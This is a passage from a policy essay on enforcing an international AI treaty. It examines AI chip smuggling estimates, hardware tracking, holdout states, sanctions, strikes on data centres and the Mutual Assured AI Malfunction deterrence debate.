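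Scher and Thiergart also warn that advanced AI could help governments defeat these methods. They designed the methods assuming that perhaps a few governments could assign the equivalent of a thousand skilled people to defeating them. A government with AI systems as good as human experts could assign the equivalent of 100,000. The inspectors could use such systems too, but they could not quickly replace millions of chips or monitors if an AI found a flaw in them.

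Spending has been small relative to the task. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that grants for research on tamper-proof monitors totaled $4.1 million in 2024, and that funders announced another $2 million to $10 million for related hardware in 2025. The monitoring equipment for Plan A would cost billions.

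## How many AI chips could go missing

The American attempt to keep advanced chips out of China is the best test so far of how well governments can control AI hardware. The United States restricted exports of these chips in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Smugglers have evaded the controls ever since, and researchers have tried to estimate how many chips got through.

### The smuggling estimates

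Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that 660,000 H100-equivalents had been smuggled to China by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up more than half of China's AI compute.

Every smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then reach a buyer in China, so Epoch AI estimated the number at both points. For the first, which it calls diversion, it listed a dozen alleged schemes from indictments and press investigations, involving about 282,000 H100-equivalents. It reduced this figure to account for false accusations and chips that never arrived, then scaled it up to include unnoticed schemes. Its central assumption is that about 25% of smuggling comes to light, so it counted each remaining chip as roughly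 four, giving a total of about 530,000 H100-equivalents.

To estimate from the other end, resale, Epoch AI multiplied the number of dealers selling banned chips in China by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters had counted between 70 and 100 dealers in 2024. Sales per dealer are much harder to estimate, and the model mostly uses values from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Epoch AI then added roughly a fifth for buyers who import chips without a dealer, and got about 700,000 chips.

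The two results are close, but this supports them less than it seems to, because some of the same cases appear in both and each estimate is so uncertain (the resale estimate runs from 230,000 to 2.3 million) that the match could be luck. The detection rate is the shakiest assumption. Epoch AI based it partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud, and gives its range as 10% to 80% in the main text but 10% to 60% in a note. A rate of 10% would imply eight times as much smuggling as 80%. About nine-tenths of the allegedly smuggled chips come from two cases, involving the companies Supermicro and Megaspeed, and neither case has reached a verdict.

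*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), a report by the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), gives a median estimate of 140,000 AI chips smuggled in 2024. Its range runs from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS researchers found 132 listings for banned chips on three Chinese online marketplaces, and cite press reports of smugglers who labelled their shipments as tea or toys. Epoch AI estimates 169,000 chips for the same year, but this only weakly confirms CNAS's figure because Epoch AI based its model of dealers on CNAS's work.

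Customs records offer a more independent check. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises a September 2026 finding that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Servers in the Supermicro case cost about $18,000 per H100-equivalent, so the $3.2 billion difference would buy around 180,000 H100-equivalents at that price. But some of these servers may have held no AI chips, and two countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons.

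Searching public documents for individual chips turns up far less. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit networks, found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in about six months. It also traced 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia. Together they were worth $13.4 million, less than 1% of the Malaysian gap. C4ADS says its findings almost certainly understate the true volume.

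### Supermicro and Megaspeed

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, and two other people over an alleged scheme to divert $2.5 billion worth of servers containing Nvidia chips. The indictment describes a front company that ordered far more servers than it could store or use, and brokers who sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI notes that the indictment specifically claims that $510 million worth reached China.

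Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and his trial has moved from November 2026 to March 2027 (Gerut, 2026, *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*). Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, and in August its board said it had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the alleged scheme. An internal inquiry in 2024 reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign of diversion, although prosecutors allege that the smuggling was going on at the time.

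Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore, imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025. Nvidia catalogued only about 86,000 of them at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch AI counts the other 50,000 as allegedly diverted, though its model allows for the possibility that none of them went to China. Megaspeed says it obeys all laws.

The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, asked Nvidia for its sales records in May 2025, and inspected Megaspeed with Singaporean police that June, according to The Legal 500's *The Megaspeed Investigation* (2026). The Justice Department then took the lead, and in mid-November 2026 both departments confirmed a criminal investigation but announced no charges. Prosecutors have since stepped up work towards possible charges, according to CNN, as cited in HeadTopics' *FBI investiga a Alice Huang y Megaspeed por contrabando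 de chips Nvidia*.

Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but a Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed kept receiving large shipments for another eight months, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says the Commerce Department had given permission. A Commerce Department inquiry stopped abruptly in late 2025 after an email from Nvidia's top lawyer, according to Notizie.it's *Megaspeed sotto indagine USA*.

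The US government has charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations. In October 2026, federal agents arrested the owner of a California company over more than $300 million worth of servers, according to the US Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026). Much less has been settled in court. The one plea deal Epoch AI mentions covers 1,776 chips. Investigations are also slow. About two years after the Megaspeed investigation began, nobody outside the investigation knows for certain where the 50,000 chips are.

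### How an agreement would differ

Export controls are a one-sided ban, because selling the restricted chips is legal inside China. Dealers there can advertise them, and buyers can install them in ordinary data centres. If China joined an AI agreement, its police and customs officers would be looking for the same chips as American officials. A Chinese company with 2,000 unregistered chips would have to hide them from its own government and from any employee who might report it. That should cut smuggling a lot, but the remaining dealers would hide their sales, which would make smuggling harder to measure.

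The United States has also spent little on enforcing its export controls. CNAS calculated that smugglers probably made about $140 million from just three reported deals, at a time when the office responsible was spending about $55 million a year on enforcement. Governments would presumably spend more if they thought their survival depended on an accurate count of chips.

But tighter rules also make smuggling more profitable. In April 2025, Washington restricted the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed to comply with the earlier rules. By July, smugglers had moved more than $1 billion worth of AI chips into China, according to a Financial Times investigation that Epoch AI cites. American rules also generally allow Chinese companies to rent chips in foreign data centres. An agreement would stop them from renting chips for forbidden training, which would give some of them more reason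 to smuggle.

The comparison with smuggling fails when the violator is a government, because a state can hide its own chips without moving them across a border. It could leave some off the register, report working chips as scrapped, or take them straight from a factory. *Article V Chip Consolidation*, part of a draft treaty on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book by two MIRI researchers, would have each country's police search for undeclared chips under the supervision of international inspectors. It acknowledges that this may not be enough if the country deliberately undermines the search.

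The United States would find this kind of cheating easier than China would. About 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI. To hide 330,000 H100-equivalents, the American government would have to conceal only about 2% of the chips in the country, while the Chinese government would have to conceal about a sixth of those in China. China could therefore be less willing to accept an error that seemed tolerable in a worldwide count.

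### What the missing 1.5% could do

*Introducing Plan A* estimates that governments could track down 98.5% of existing chips. The world had about 22 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's figure that 660,000 is 3% of the total. If 1.5% stayed missing, that would be 330,000 H100-equivalents. Running at 40% of peak speed for 90 days, they could perform about 10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the highest limit in MIRI's draft agreement.

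The stock has grown a great deal since then. Epoch AI expects Nvidia alone to sell chips equivalent to 23 million H100s in 2026. Google's in-house chips added the equivalent of another 2 million in the third quarter, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. The total will probably reach about 50 million by the end of the year. The table shows what a single project could do if it had every missing chip.

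| Share of chips tracked | Missing from 22 million | FLOP in 90 days | Missing from 50 million | FLOP in 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1.1 million | 3 × 10^27 | 2.5 million | 8 × 10^27 |
| 98.5% | 330,000 | 1 × 10^27 | 750,000 | 2 × 10^27 |
| 99.9% | 22,000 | 7 × 10^25 | 50,000 | 2 × 10^26 |
| 99.99% | 2,200 | 7 × 10^24 | 5,000 | 2 × 10^25 |

No secret project would get all the missing chips. Some would be broken, some would be in storerooms, and many would belong to small owners with no interest in such a project. But a government that had planned ahead and arranged for chips to go missing might own most of them.

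Even tracking 99.99% of the chips would not enforce MIRI's limits, because the 2,200 untracked chips from the smaller stock could pass 10^24 FLOP in about two weeks. Counting chips works much better for keeping a cheat behind everyone else. Epoch AI judges in *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* that smuggling is unlikely to supply the millions of chips China would need to significantly close the gap with the big American cloud companies. Export controls can therefore be reasonably successful even if 3% of chips leak, though a leak of that size could make a freeze fail.

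Tracking 98.5% of AI chips would be hard but might be possible. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. If auditors found all of those companies' chips, they would still need to find about 95% of everyone else's. Customer records from Nvidia, TSMC and others should help to trace the chips outside the biggest data centres.

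Smuggled chips are a large part of that remainder. They made up 3% of the stock, twice the 1.5% that Plan A expects to stay missing. Many are probably running in Chinese companies' data centres, and their owners might declare them if China joined the agreement and promised not to punish anyone.

Auditors would also need to know the true total of chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, which works from company accounts, analysts' estimates and press reports, says most of its figures could be off by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. It doesn't subtract chips that have worn out. Auditors with full access to the makers' books could be much more accurate, but to get within a 1.5% margin they would still need a record of every scrapped chip, because otherwise they couldn't tell whether a missing chip had been scrapped or hidden.

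### How new chips could slip through

New chips are easier to control because few companies can make them. An AI chip combines one or more logic dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, with high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which supplies data as fast as the dies need it. TSMC makes the logic dies for Nvidia and joins the parts into a finished chip. Much of the memory comes from two South Korean companies, Samsung and SK Hynix.

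Inspectors could check these companies' records against each other. For instance, each of Nvidia's Blackwell chips contains two logic dies and eight stacks of memory, so eight million stacks should yield a million chips, minus documented failures. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) describes a rough version of this accounting that estimates how much of each component the leading chip designers use.

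The suppliers could also afford to turn away suspicious customers. TSMC and the main memory makers have more orders in 2026 than they can fill, and some customers are offering double the usual price, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank.

Parts have still leaked from this supply chain. When engineers took apart the Ascend 910C, the leading AI chip from the Chinese company Huawei in 2025, they found logic dies from TSMC and memory from Samsung and SK Hynix. Epoch AI reports that Huawei had built up large supplies of both by stockpiling and smuggling. A smuggler who moves components instead of finished chips would not appear on Nvidia's customer list.

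China's own production is still small by Nvidia's standards. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. Huawei's chips are also much weaker, so its output comes to only 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's. Memory is what holds it back:

| Huawei's chips in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory, probably Chinese-made |
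| 430,000 | Stockpiled HBM, and HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| 240,000 | Chinese-made HBM |
| 80,000 | Other smuggled HBM |

If Huawei had to rely on Chinese-made HBM, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's until 2028. But CXMT, China's largest memory maker, is expanding quickly. As the HBM shortage eases, the weaker performance of Huawei's chips will become the main obstacle. SMIC, the Chinese company that makes Huawei's logic dies, can't buy the most advanced manufacturing machines and fits only about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

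These figures are much less reassuring about a secret project than about an open race. A tenth of Huawei's output for 2026 would be 88,000 H100-equivalents, nearly enough to fill a hidden site of 100,000. Foreign sales records would not reveal these chips, because no foreign company would have sold them. Inspectors would have to count output inside SMIC's and CXMT's plants, and the Chinese government would have to let them stay.

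### Chips that prove where they are

Chips that could prove their location would make many of these searches unnecessary. In 2025, CNAS recommended that chip designers add software for this, and that the US government allow foreign owners to import chips only if they periodically prove the chips are not in China. Digital Watch's *US pushes chip manufacturing to boost AI dominance* says that the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 also suggested tracking chips' locations, and that companies such as Google already use similar methods. Neither document created a legal duty.

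Location checks might have resolved the Megaspeed case much sooner. If 50,000 chips had left Malaysia, they would either have reported from the wrong country or stopped reporting. Investigators would have known which chips to look for and who had sold them. Without these checks, they asked Nvidia for its sales records and visited the company.

A government would be harder to catch this way than a smuggler, because it could disconnect its chips, say they had failed and refuse to let anyone look for them. Older chips are another problem, since they would need an update that anyone hiding them would not install.

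If governments made location checks compulsory soon, most of the world's AI compute could have them fairly quickly. The total computing power of AI chips sold each year has been growing about 2.5-fold annually. At that rate, the chips sold in 2027 would have more computing power than all those in use at the end of 2026. Older chips would then make up a smaller share of the total, but the number already missing would not fall. If a freeze stopped chip production before then, inspectors would be left with mostly chips that can't report where they are.

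## States that refuse to join or openly break the agreement

How much a rogue state matters depends on what it can build and what the parties are willing to do about it. Scher and colleagues think that if the United States and China stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up within a couple of years. That is plausible only for a developer with access to many modern chips, which most of the likely holdouts don't have.

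### What four outsiders could build

North Korea has skilled engineers and stolen money, but hardly any modern chips. *語音合成至人臉辨識！北韓瘋「發展AI」 避制裁使用輝達骨灰級顯卡* (羅, 2026) describes a South Korean institute's review of AI papers that North Korean researchers published between 2023 and 2026. The researchers had used Nvidia's Tesla P100, a consumer graphics card and a phone processor, all launched between 2016 and 2018. A P100 performs at most about 2 × 10^13 operations per second, so about 50 of them match one H100. But 4,000 P100s running for a year at 40% of peak speed would pass 10^24 FLOP, the top limit in MIRI's draft. Nothing in the papers suggests that North Korea has a machine of that size.

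North Korea would have more trouble finding a seller for advanced chips and somewhere to run them than paying for them. The theft of about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, which GSMinfo's *Північна Корея показала власного ШІ-чат-бота, з яким не можна говорити про політику* attributes to North Korean hackers, would have paid for some 48,000 H100 chips at 2025 prices. The political scientist Kim Sang-bae points out that the country is short of electricity and data as well as chips, but in *North Korea’s AI is reshaping nuclear deterrence*, Kim thinks it can still do a lot of damage by fitting modest AI into drones and cyberattacks.

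Russia is better placed. In 2021 the internet company Yandex had a supercomputer with about 1,600 Nvidia A100s, each roughly a third as fast as an H100. Running at 40% of peak speed, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in about two months. Russia also has plenty of power and strong mathematicians, although many technical workers left after it invaded Ukraine in 2022. It can't make advanced chips and has to buy them through intermediaries. Iran has many engineers but no publicly known AI machine on that scale, and its grid suffers frequent shortages.

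A rich country with no hostile record could do far more than any of these three. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) is an example, though there is no particular reason to expect it to refuse to join. In 2023 a government-backed institute in Abu Dhabi released Falcon 180B, an open-weight model with 180 billion weights. The institute trained it on 3.5 trillion fragments of text, using chips rented from Amazon. The rule of thumb of six FLOP per weight per fragment puts the training at nearly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, almost four times MIRI's limit.

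| | Chips | Power | Talent | Suppliers if the US and China enforced the agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | Very old, second-hand | Scarce | Small pool | Smugglers, mostly through China |
| Iran | Few | Large grid, frequent shortages | Many engineers, many emigrants | Smugglers |
| Russia | Thousands, mostly older | Plentiful | Strong, but depleted since 2022 | Intermediaries in other countries |
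| UAE | Many and modern | Plentiful | Largely foreign | None for new chips, but it would keep those it had |

Other governments would find it much harder to sanction or bomb a friendly trading partner than North Korea. But a country like the UAE depends on foreign companies and foreign staff, and Washington could order American firms to switch off their machines there and leave.

Russia and the UAE could therefore both cross MIRI's limit fairly easily. The largest training runs need far more chips. A run of 10^26 FLOP in 90 days takes about 32,000 H100s, and of these four countries, only the UAE could plausibly assemble that many without a smuggling operation much larger than any North Korea is known to have managed.

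### Renting, stealing and offering shelter

A state without AI chips can rent access to them. Data Center Dynamics reported that the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, had warned that North Korea could use shell companies to reach commercial cloud services and train military AI on them. The study behind the warning, 38 North's *North Korea's Artificial Intelligence Research* (2024), did not accuse any particular cloud company. Renting the chips would cost little. A training run that passes 10^24 FLOP takes about 700,000 hours of H100 time, or roughly $1.7 million at $2.50 an hour.

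Under an agreement, renting AI chips in a member state should be harder than it is now, because any cluster big enough to be useful would be in a monitored building, and a data centre that hosted a customer's forbidden run would itself be in violation. MIRI's draft makes each state responsible for its part of a job split between countries, such as when a company in one country hires an engineer in a second to operate chips in a third. Customers could still rent from data centres in states outside the agreement, so a rich non-member could be dangerous even if it had no AI ambitions of its own.

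A state could avoid training a model by stealing a finished one. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. That fits on a portable drive, and a connection of one gigabit per second could copy it in a little over two hours. The state could then run the model on about sixteen H100s, which have enough memory to hold it. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) called security at most AI companies "remarkably lax" in September 2025.

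Under a freeze, the most advanced legal models would stop improving, so a stolen model would not go out of date and one successful break-in might be enough. But the thief would get only an existing model, and would still need chips to make it stronger.

Companies might also move to a state that welcomed them. They could easily take their model weights and staff, but a data centre full of chips would be harder to move, and the parties to the agreement could refuse export licences for the chips. The staff may be the bigger worry. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. They also cite the head of an Amazon AI lab, who thought fewer than 150 people could be trusted to build a frontier model if given a huge amount of compute. A state that attracted even a few dozen of those 150 would have a serious research team.

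Under MIRI's draft, the parties would interview such researchers and keep track of where they work. Paying them could also help. In 1994 the United States, Russia and others set up the International Science and Technology Center, which gave former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills abroad. A similar scheme for AI researchers would cost more per person, because they are much better paid, but it would cover far fewer people.

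### The A. Q. Khan network

Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, showed that a private supplier can help states get technology they cannot buy openly. In the early 1970s he worked in the Netherlands for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He took centrifuge designs and supplier lists back to Pakistan and used them to build its enrichment programme. From the late 1980s he and his associates sold the technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya.

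Khan's network spread its work across countries where each step was legal or looked harmless. A factory in Malaysia made precision parts, middlemen in Dubai handled the shipping, and engineers and workshops in Europe, Turkey and South Africa supplied the rest. Libya ordered parts for 10,000 centrifuges and received a bomb design. In October 2003, American and British intelligence had a German ship carrying centrifuge parts diverted to Italy, and two months later Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme. Khan confessed on television in February 2004, and Pakistan's president pardoned him the next day.

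Khan's customers got very different results. Iran built an enrichment industry on his centrifuge designs, and North Korea gained a second route to a bomb. Libya, with less industry and fewer specialists, had enriched almost no uranium after years of buying. A state that buys AI chips without the people to run them would probably fare more like Libya.

An AI version of Khan's network would be easier to run in one respect, because brokers can resell finished chips from existing data centres, and the smuggling cases show that such brokers exist. Manufacturing would be harder, because a Malaysian workshop could make centrifuge parts but could not make a copy of an H100. If the parties controlled the few plants that make advanced chips, the only chips the network could sell would be those that had already leaked. It could still sell stolen weights and training methods, which factory inspections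 would not stop.

The UN Security Council responded to the network in 2004 by requiring every state to outlaw private trafficking in weapons of mass destruction. An AI agreement would need a similar rule from the start that also binds countries that haven't joined.

### Inducements and chip denial

In MIRI's draft, Scher and colleagues prefer to win holdouts over. They suggest offering them security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, much as the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with reactors. This could be a good bargain for a country with no prospect of building frontier AI itself.

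North Korea shows how such a bargain can hold and then fail. In 1994 it agreed to freeze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and two reactors. The freeze lasted eight years, but in that time North Korea bought centrifuge technology from Khan. The deal collapsed in 2002, when the United States accused North Korea of having a secret enrichment programme. The inducement usefully stopped the activity that inspectors could see, but North Korea still wanted a bomb.

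If a state refuses to join, the next step is to stop selling it chips and chipmaking equipment. The evidence from North Korea is encouraging. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that the head of the AI institute at Kim Il Sung University said UN sanctions significantly obstruct cooperation on AI, and that North Korea sends researchers to Russia and elsewhere. His university's new chatbot probably runs on a foreign open-weight model, and the chips used in the country's published research are eight to ten years old. Poverty, isolation and other factors also hold North Korea back, but export controls have clearly made modern hardware hard to get.

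Those controls worked even though China did not enforce them strictly. According to 羅, the same South Korean institute thinks North Korea may get its chips through a supply network centred on China, with help from shippers and banks in Southeast Asia. If China helped found the agreement, it would have strong reasons to close that route. Cutting off chips would do much less against a country that had stockpiled them before the agreement began.

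### What sanctions have achieved

Sanctions have rarely made a determined government give up a weapon. North Korea left the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The Security Council then imposed its first sanctions on the country, which has tested five more bombs since. Scher and colleagues cite these sanctions as a precedent for punishing a state that has withdrawn from an agreement, but concede that the weapons programme continued.

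Iran is a more mixed case. Years of sanctions helped bring it to the 2015 nuclear deal, in which it accepted intrusive inspections and a 3.67% limit on uranium enrichment in exchange for sanctions relief. Inspectors repeatedly confirmed that it was complying. The United States left the deal in 2018 and restored its sanctions, and from 2019 Iran exceeded one limit after another. By June 2025 it had a stockpile of uranium enriched to 60%, close to the 90% needed for a bomb, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*. Iran was under heavy sanctions both before the deal and after the United States left it, but in the earlier period it could get relief by complying.

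Since the spring of 2026, the United States has gone further and blockaded Iran's ports. By early December its navy had redirected at least 163 vessels, and President Trump said the pressure was enough to keep Iran in check without a deal, according to CBS News' *Live Updates*. Iran has not yielded and insists on seven conditions for reopening the Strait of Hormuz. The British navy's monitoring centre counted at least 17 attacks on ships in the area in November.

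Sanctions can also slow a programme without ending it, by making parts expensive and deliveries unreliable. The delay would be more valuable for AI than it was for nuclear weapons if the parties used the time well. A state several years behind the frontier has to keep buying hardware for years to catch up, whereas North Korea needed only enough plutonium for a few bombs.

### Sabotage and air strikes

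If sanctions fail, MIRI's draft permits "protective actions", including hacking a project, seizing its chips and bombing its data centres. The acting state must publicly name its targets and its conditions for stopping, and it may not use the threat as an excuse to take territory or change a government. Other parties promise not to retaliate, and the Executive Council reviews the action afterwards. Scher and colleagues base this on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but many lawyers deny that the right covers a threat that is not yet imminent. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981.

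The best-known example of sabotage is Stuxnet, a computer worm that the United States and Israel reportedly used to wreck centrifuges at Iran's Natanz plant. It probably destroyed about 1,000 of them by 2010. Iran replaced them and was soon enriching more uranium than before. The worm killed no one, but it delayed Iran's enrichment program by only months, or perhaps a year or two.

The bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is a weaker precedent for using force than it seems. Israeli jets destroyed the reactor, near Baghdad, on 7 June 1981, and Iraq never rebuilt it. However, French technicians worked at the site and international inspectors visited it, which would have made it difficult to use for a bomb. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in a 2011 study that the raid led Saddam Hussein to start a determined secret weapons programme, which he had not had before. That programme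 had to enrich uranium, which was slower than using a reactor, and it had not produced a bomb by 1991. The raid may therefore have delayed an Iraqi bomb while making Iraq want one more, and it certainly moved the work out of sight. By contrast, Israel bombed a reactor in Syria in 2007, and Syria is not known to have started another.

Estimates of how far the June 2025 strikes set back Iran's nuclear programme ranged from months to many years. Price, Jalonick and colleagues (2025) reported the first American assessment, and the Arms Control Association's *Israel and U.S. Strike Iran's Nuclear Program* collected the competing ones.

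| Who judged, and when | Effect of the strikes |
|---|---|
| US Defense Intelligence Agency, June 2025 | A setback of a few months |
| Head of the IAEA, June 2025 | Iran could resume enrichment in months |
| Israel Atomic Energy Commission, June 2025 | A setback of many years |
| Pentagon, July 2025 | A setback of one to two years |
| US intelligence, as reported in May 2026 | Time needed for a bomb rose from 3–6 months to 9–12 months |

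The last row is the best current estimate. It comes from *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report in The Express Tribune, which adds that two months of further war in 2026 had not changed it. The strikes therefore added between three and nine months. The estimate covers the time Iran would need after deciding to build a bomb, so it doesn't shrink while Iran waits. Iran seems to have waited, at least at the known sites. The head of the IAEA told the Security Council on 27 October 2026 that the agency had seen no repairs at any of the bombed plants since June 2025, according to The Straits Times' *UN nuclear inspectors see no evidence Iran repaired US-bombed sites* (2026).

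But the strikes that brought this gain also left inspectors knowing much less about Iran's nuclear programme. Before the strikes, IAEA inspectors were in Iran's nuclear facilities almost daily. The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* reports that they can now visit only the Bushehr power station, and cannot account for the uranium enriched to 60% or for another 8,600 kg of less enriched material. Inspectors were due at the Isfahan enrichment plant on 13 June 2025, the day after Iran declared it. *IAEA unable to verify Iran's uranium stockpile after losing access* (Weiss, 2026) reports that the bombing began that morning and that no inspector has ever seen the plant. Iran's nuclear chief now says the country built underground sites because of the threat of attack, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without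 condemning strikes* (2026).

An attack on AI data centres might cause a longer delay than the attacks on Iran's nuclear programme did. Iran's programme recovered quickly on paper because its most valuable product, enriched uranium, was compact enough to survive in a tunnel. An AI project's staff can similarly copy its model weights and hide them anywhere, but those copies preserve only the existing model. Training a stronger one takes thousands of chips, and the project couldn't replace any it lost if the parties controlled chip production. The former inspector David Albright said of Israel's killings of Iranian scientists that "knowledge can't be bombed" but know-how can be destroyed. In AI, chips may be an easier target than scientists, and destroying them at night would kill far fewer people.

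### The drone strikes on Amazon's data centres

Iran was the first to show that data centres are easy to hit. On 1 March 2026, in the first days of the American and Israeli war against it, Iranian drones struck two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a drone that landed near a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Amazon reported structural damage and disrupted power, according to Fortune (2026). The attack knocked out two of the three groups of data centres that make up Amazon's UAE region. Kahn (2026) reported that banks and payment services were among those that lost service. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* reports that Iran confirmed it had aimed at the data centres, and that this was the first confirmed military attack on one of the giant cloud companies.

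These sites were in a rich country with modern air defences, and drones are cheap compared with the buildings they hit. A state could evidently interrupt a training run this way. It is less clear whether it could end the project, since an outage can leave the chips intact and a rogue state could spread its machines over several sites. The attack also shows that rogue states can strike back. A country that bombed another's data centres would put its own at risk, along with those of its allies and of uninvolved companies.

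### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think threats of sabotage could restrain AI development with or without a treaty. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, wrote the paper with Eric Schmidt, who used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang, who was then head of the data company Scale AI.

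Their argument starts with a government whose rival is close to superintelligence. The rival could dominate everyone else if it kept control of the superintelligence, and would endanger everyone if it lost control. Either outcome threatens the government's survival, so it will try to disable the project, and it has many ways to do that. Every government can work this out in advance, so none should expect to get away with a bid for dominance.

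Hendrycks and colleagues arrange the possible attacks as a ladder, starting with spying and then covert sabotage, such as corrupting training data or making chips fail more often. Training runs often go wrong anyway, so sabotage can pass for an ordinary failure. The next rungs are open cyberattacks on data centres or their power stations, then physical strikes, and finally threats against things unrelated to AI. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to agree on what each rung means, build data centres far from cities, leave them unfortified, and let each other see enough to tell a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service.

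*Superintelligence Strategy* dismisses a voluntary moratorium because armies want exactly the capabilities it would forbid, and because a treaty without verification or force would be "toothless". MIRI's draft agreement has both, so it is closer than it looks to the paper's own proposal, mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), in which states deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Without inspections, MIRI's agreement would be roughly equivalent to MAIM.

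In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, one of the main criticisms, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney leave aside whether governments should behave like this but doubt that they would, because AI lacks features that made nuclear deterrence work. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but it is unclear which step in AI development should trigger an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that there is a usable red line, the point at which AI systems take over AI research entirely and design their own successors. They add that deterrence can survive some vagueness. American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to a sufficiently destructive cyberattack without defining how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has tried to find out.

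Companies hand over their research to AI one task at a time, which makes that reply less convincing, because a government could stay just short of "entirely" for as long as it liked. David Abecassis, who helped write MIRI's draft, has the opposite worry, that the last stage could take only days or weeks and leave no time to react. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put that stage at months to years. Numerical limits would help with both problems, since they would draw the line earlier and in units that inspectors can measure.

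Rivals must also be able to tell when a state has crossed the line. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that this is harder than Hendrycks and colleagues admit. A sudden advance might surprise everyone, and poor intelligence could lead a state to attack a harmless project. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race for superintelligence itself, which would frighten governments whether or not anyone had proposed a deterrence doctrine. That reply is reasonable, but it doesn't show that threats of sabotage would make governments better informed.

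Hendrycks and colleagues expect few governments to bury their data centres. They say it would take three to five times as long as building above ground, push total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and leave the site open to sabotage during construction. But their figures are for the world's largest supercomputers. A site with 100,000 chips, which might fit in a mine, could have hundreds of times the computing power needed to break MIRI's limits. Iran, whose economy is much smaller than China's, has put a good deal of its nuclear programme underground. Al-Monitor's *Could Iran’s nuclear ambitions harden as war escalates?* (2026) describes fresh alarm in September about one such site, Pickaxe Mountain, which Trump had repeatedly threatened to strike.

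The political scientist Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, raise what seems to me the hardest objection to a deterrence theory.

A government loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it might as well try. In the earlier example, dominance was worth 200. If the project cost 5, a government confident of controlling its AI would gain on average by racing if sabotage had more than about a 2.4% chance of failing. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the threat of sabotage is useful even if it doesn't stop the race, because it forces the racer to spend heavily on protection and steers it away from the riskiest methods, and because a racer that ignores every warning has revealed its intentions. They also doubt that any government would press on against such a response. But in replying this way, they concede that losing the project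 is not much of a penalty, and that real deterrence depends on the upper rungs of the ladder, where the threat is war.

Escalation is therefore hard to separate from the rest of the plan. Rehman and colleagues call the threat of sabotage coercive, while Hendrycks and Khoja call it self-defence against a bid for total power. Hendrycks and Khoja acknowledge that a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might choose outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. The campaign against Iran's nuclear programme, which they cite as a parallel, grew from twelve days of strikes in 2025 into a much larger war eight months later.

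### When the violator is the United States or China

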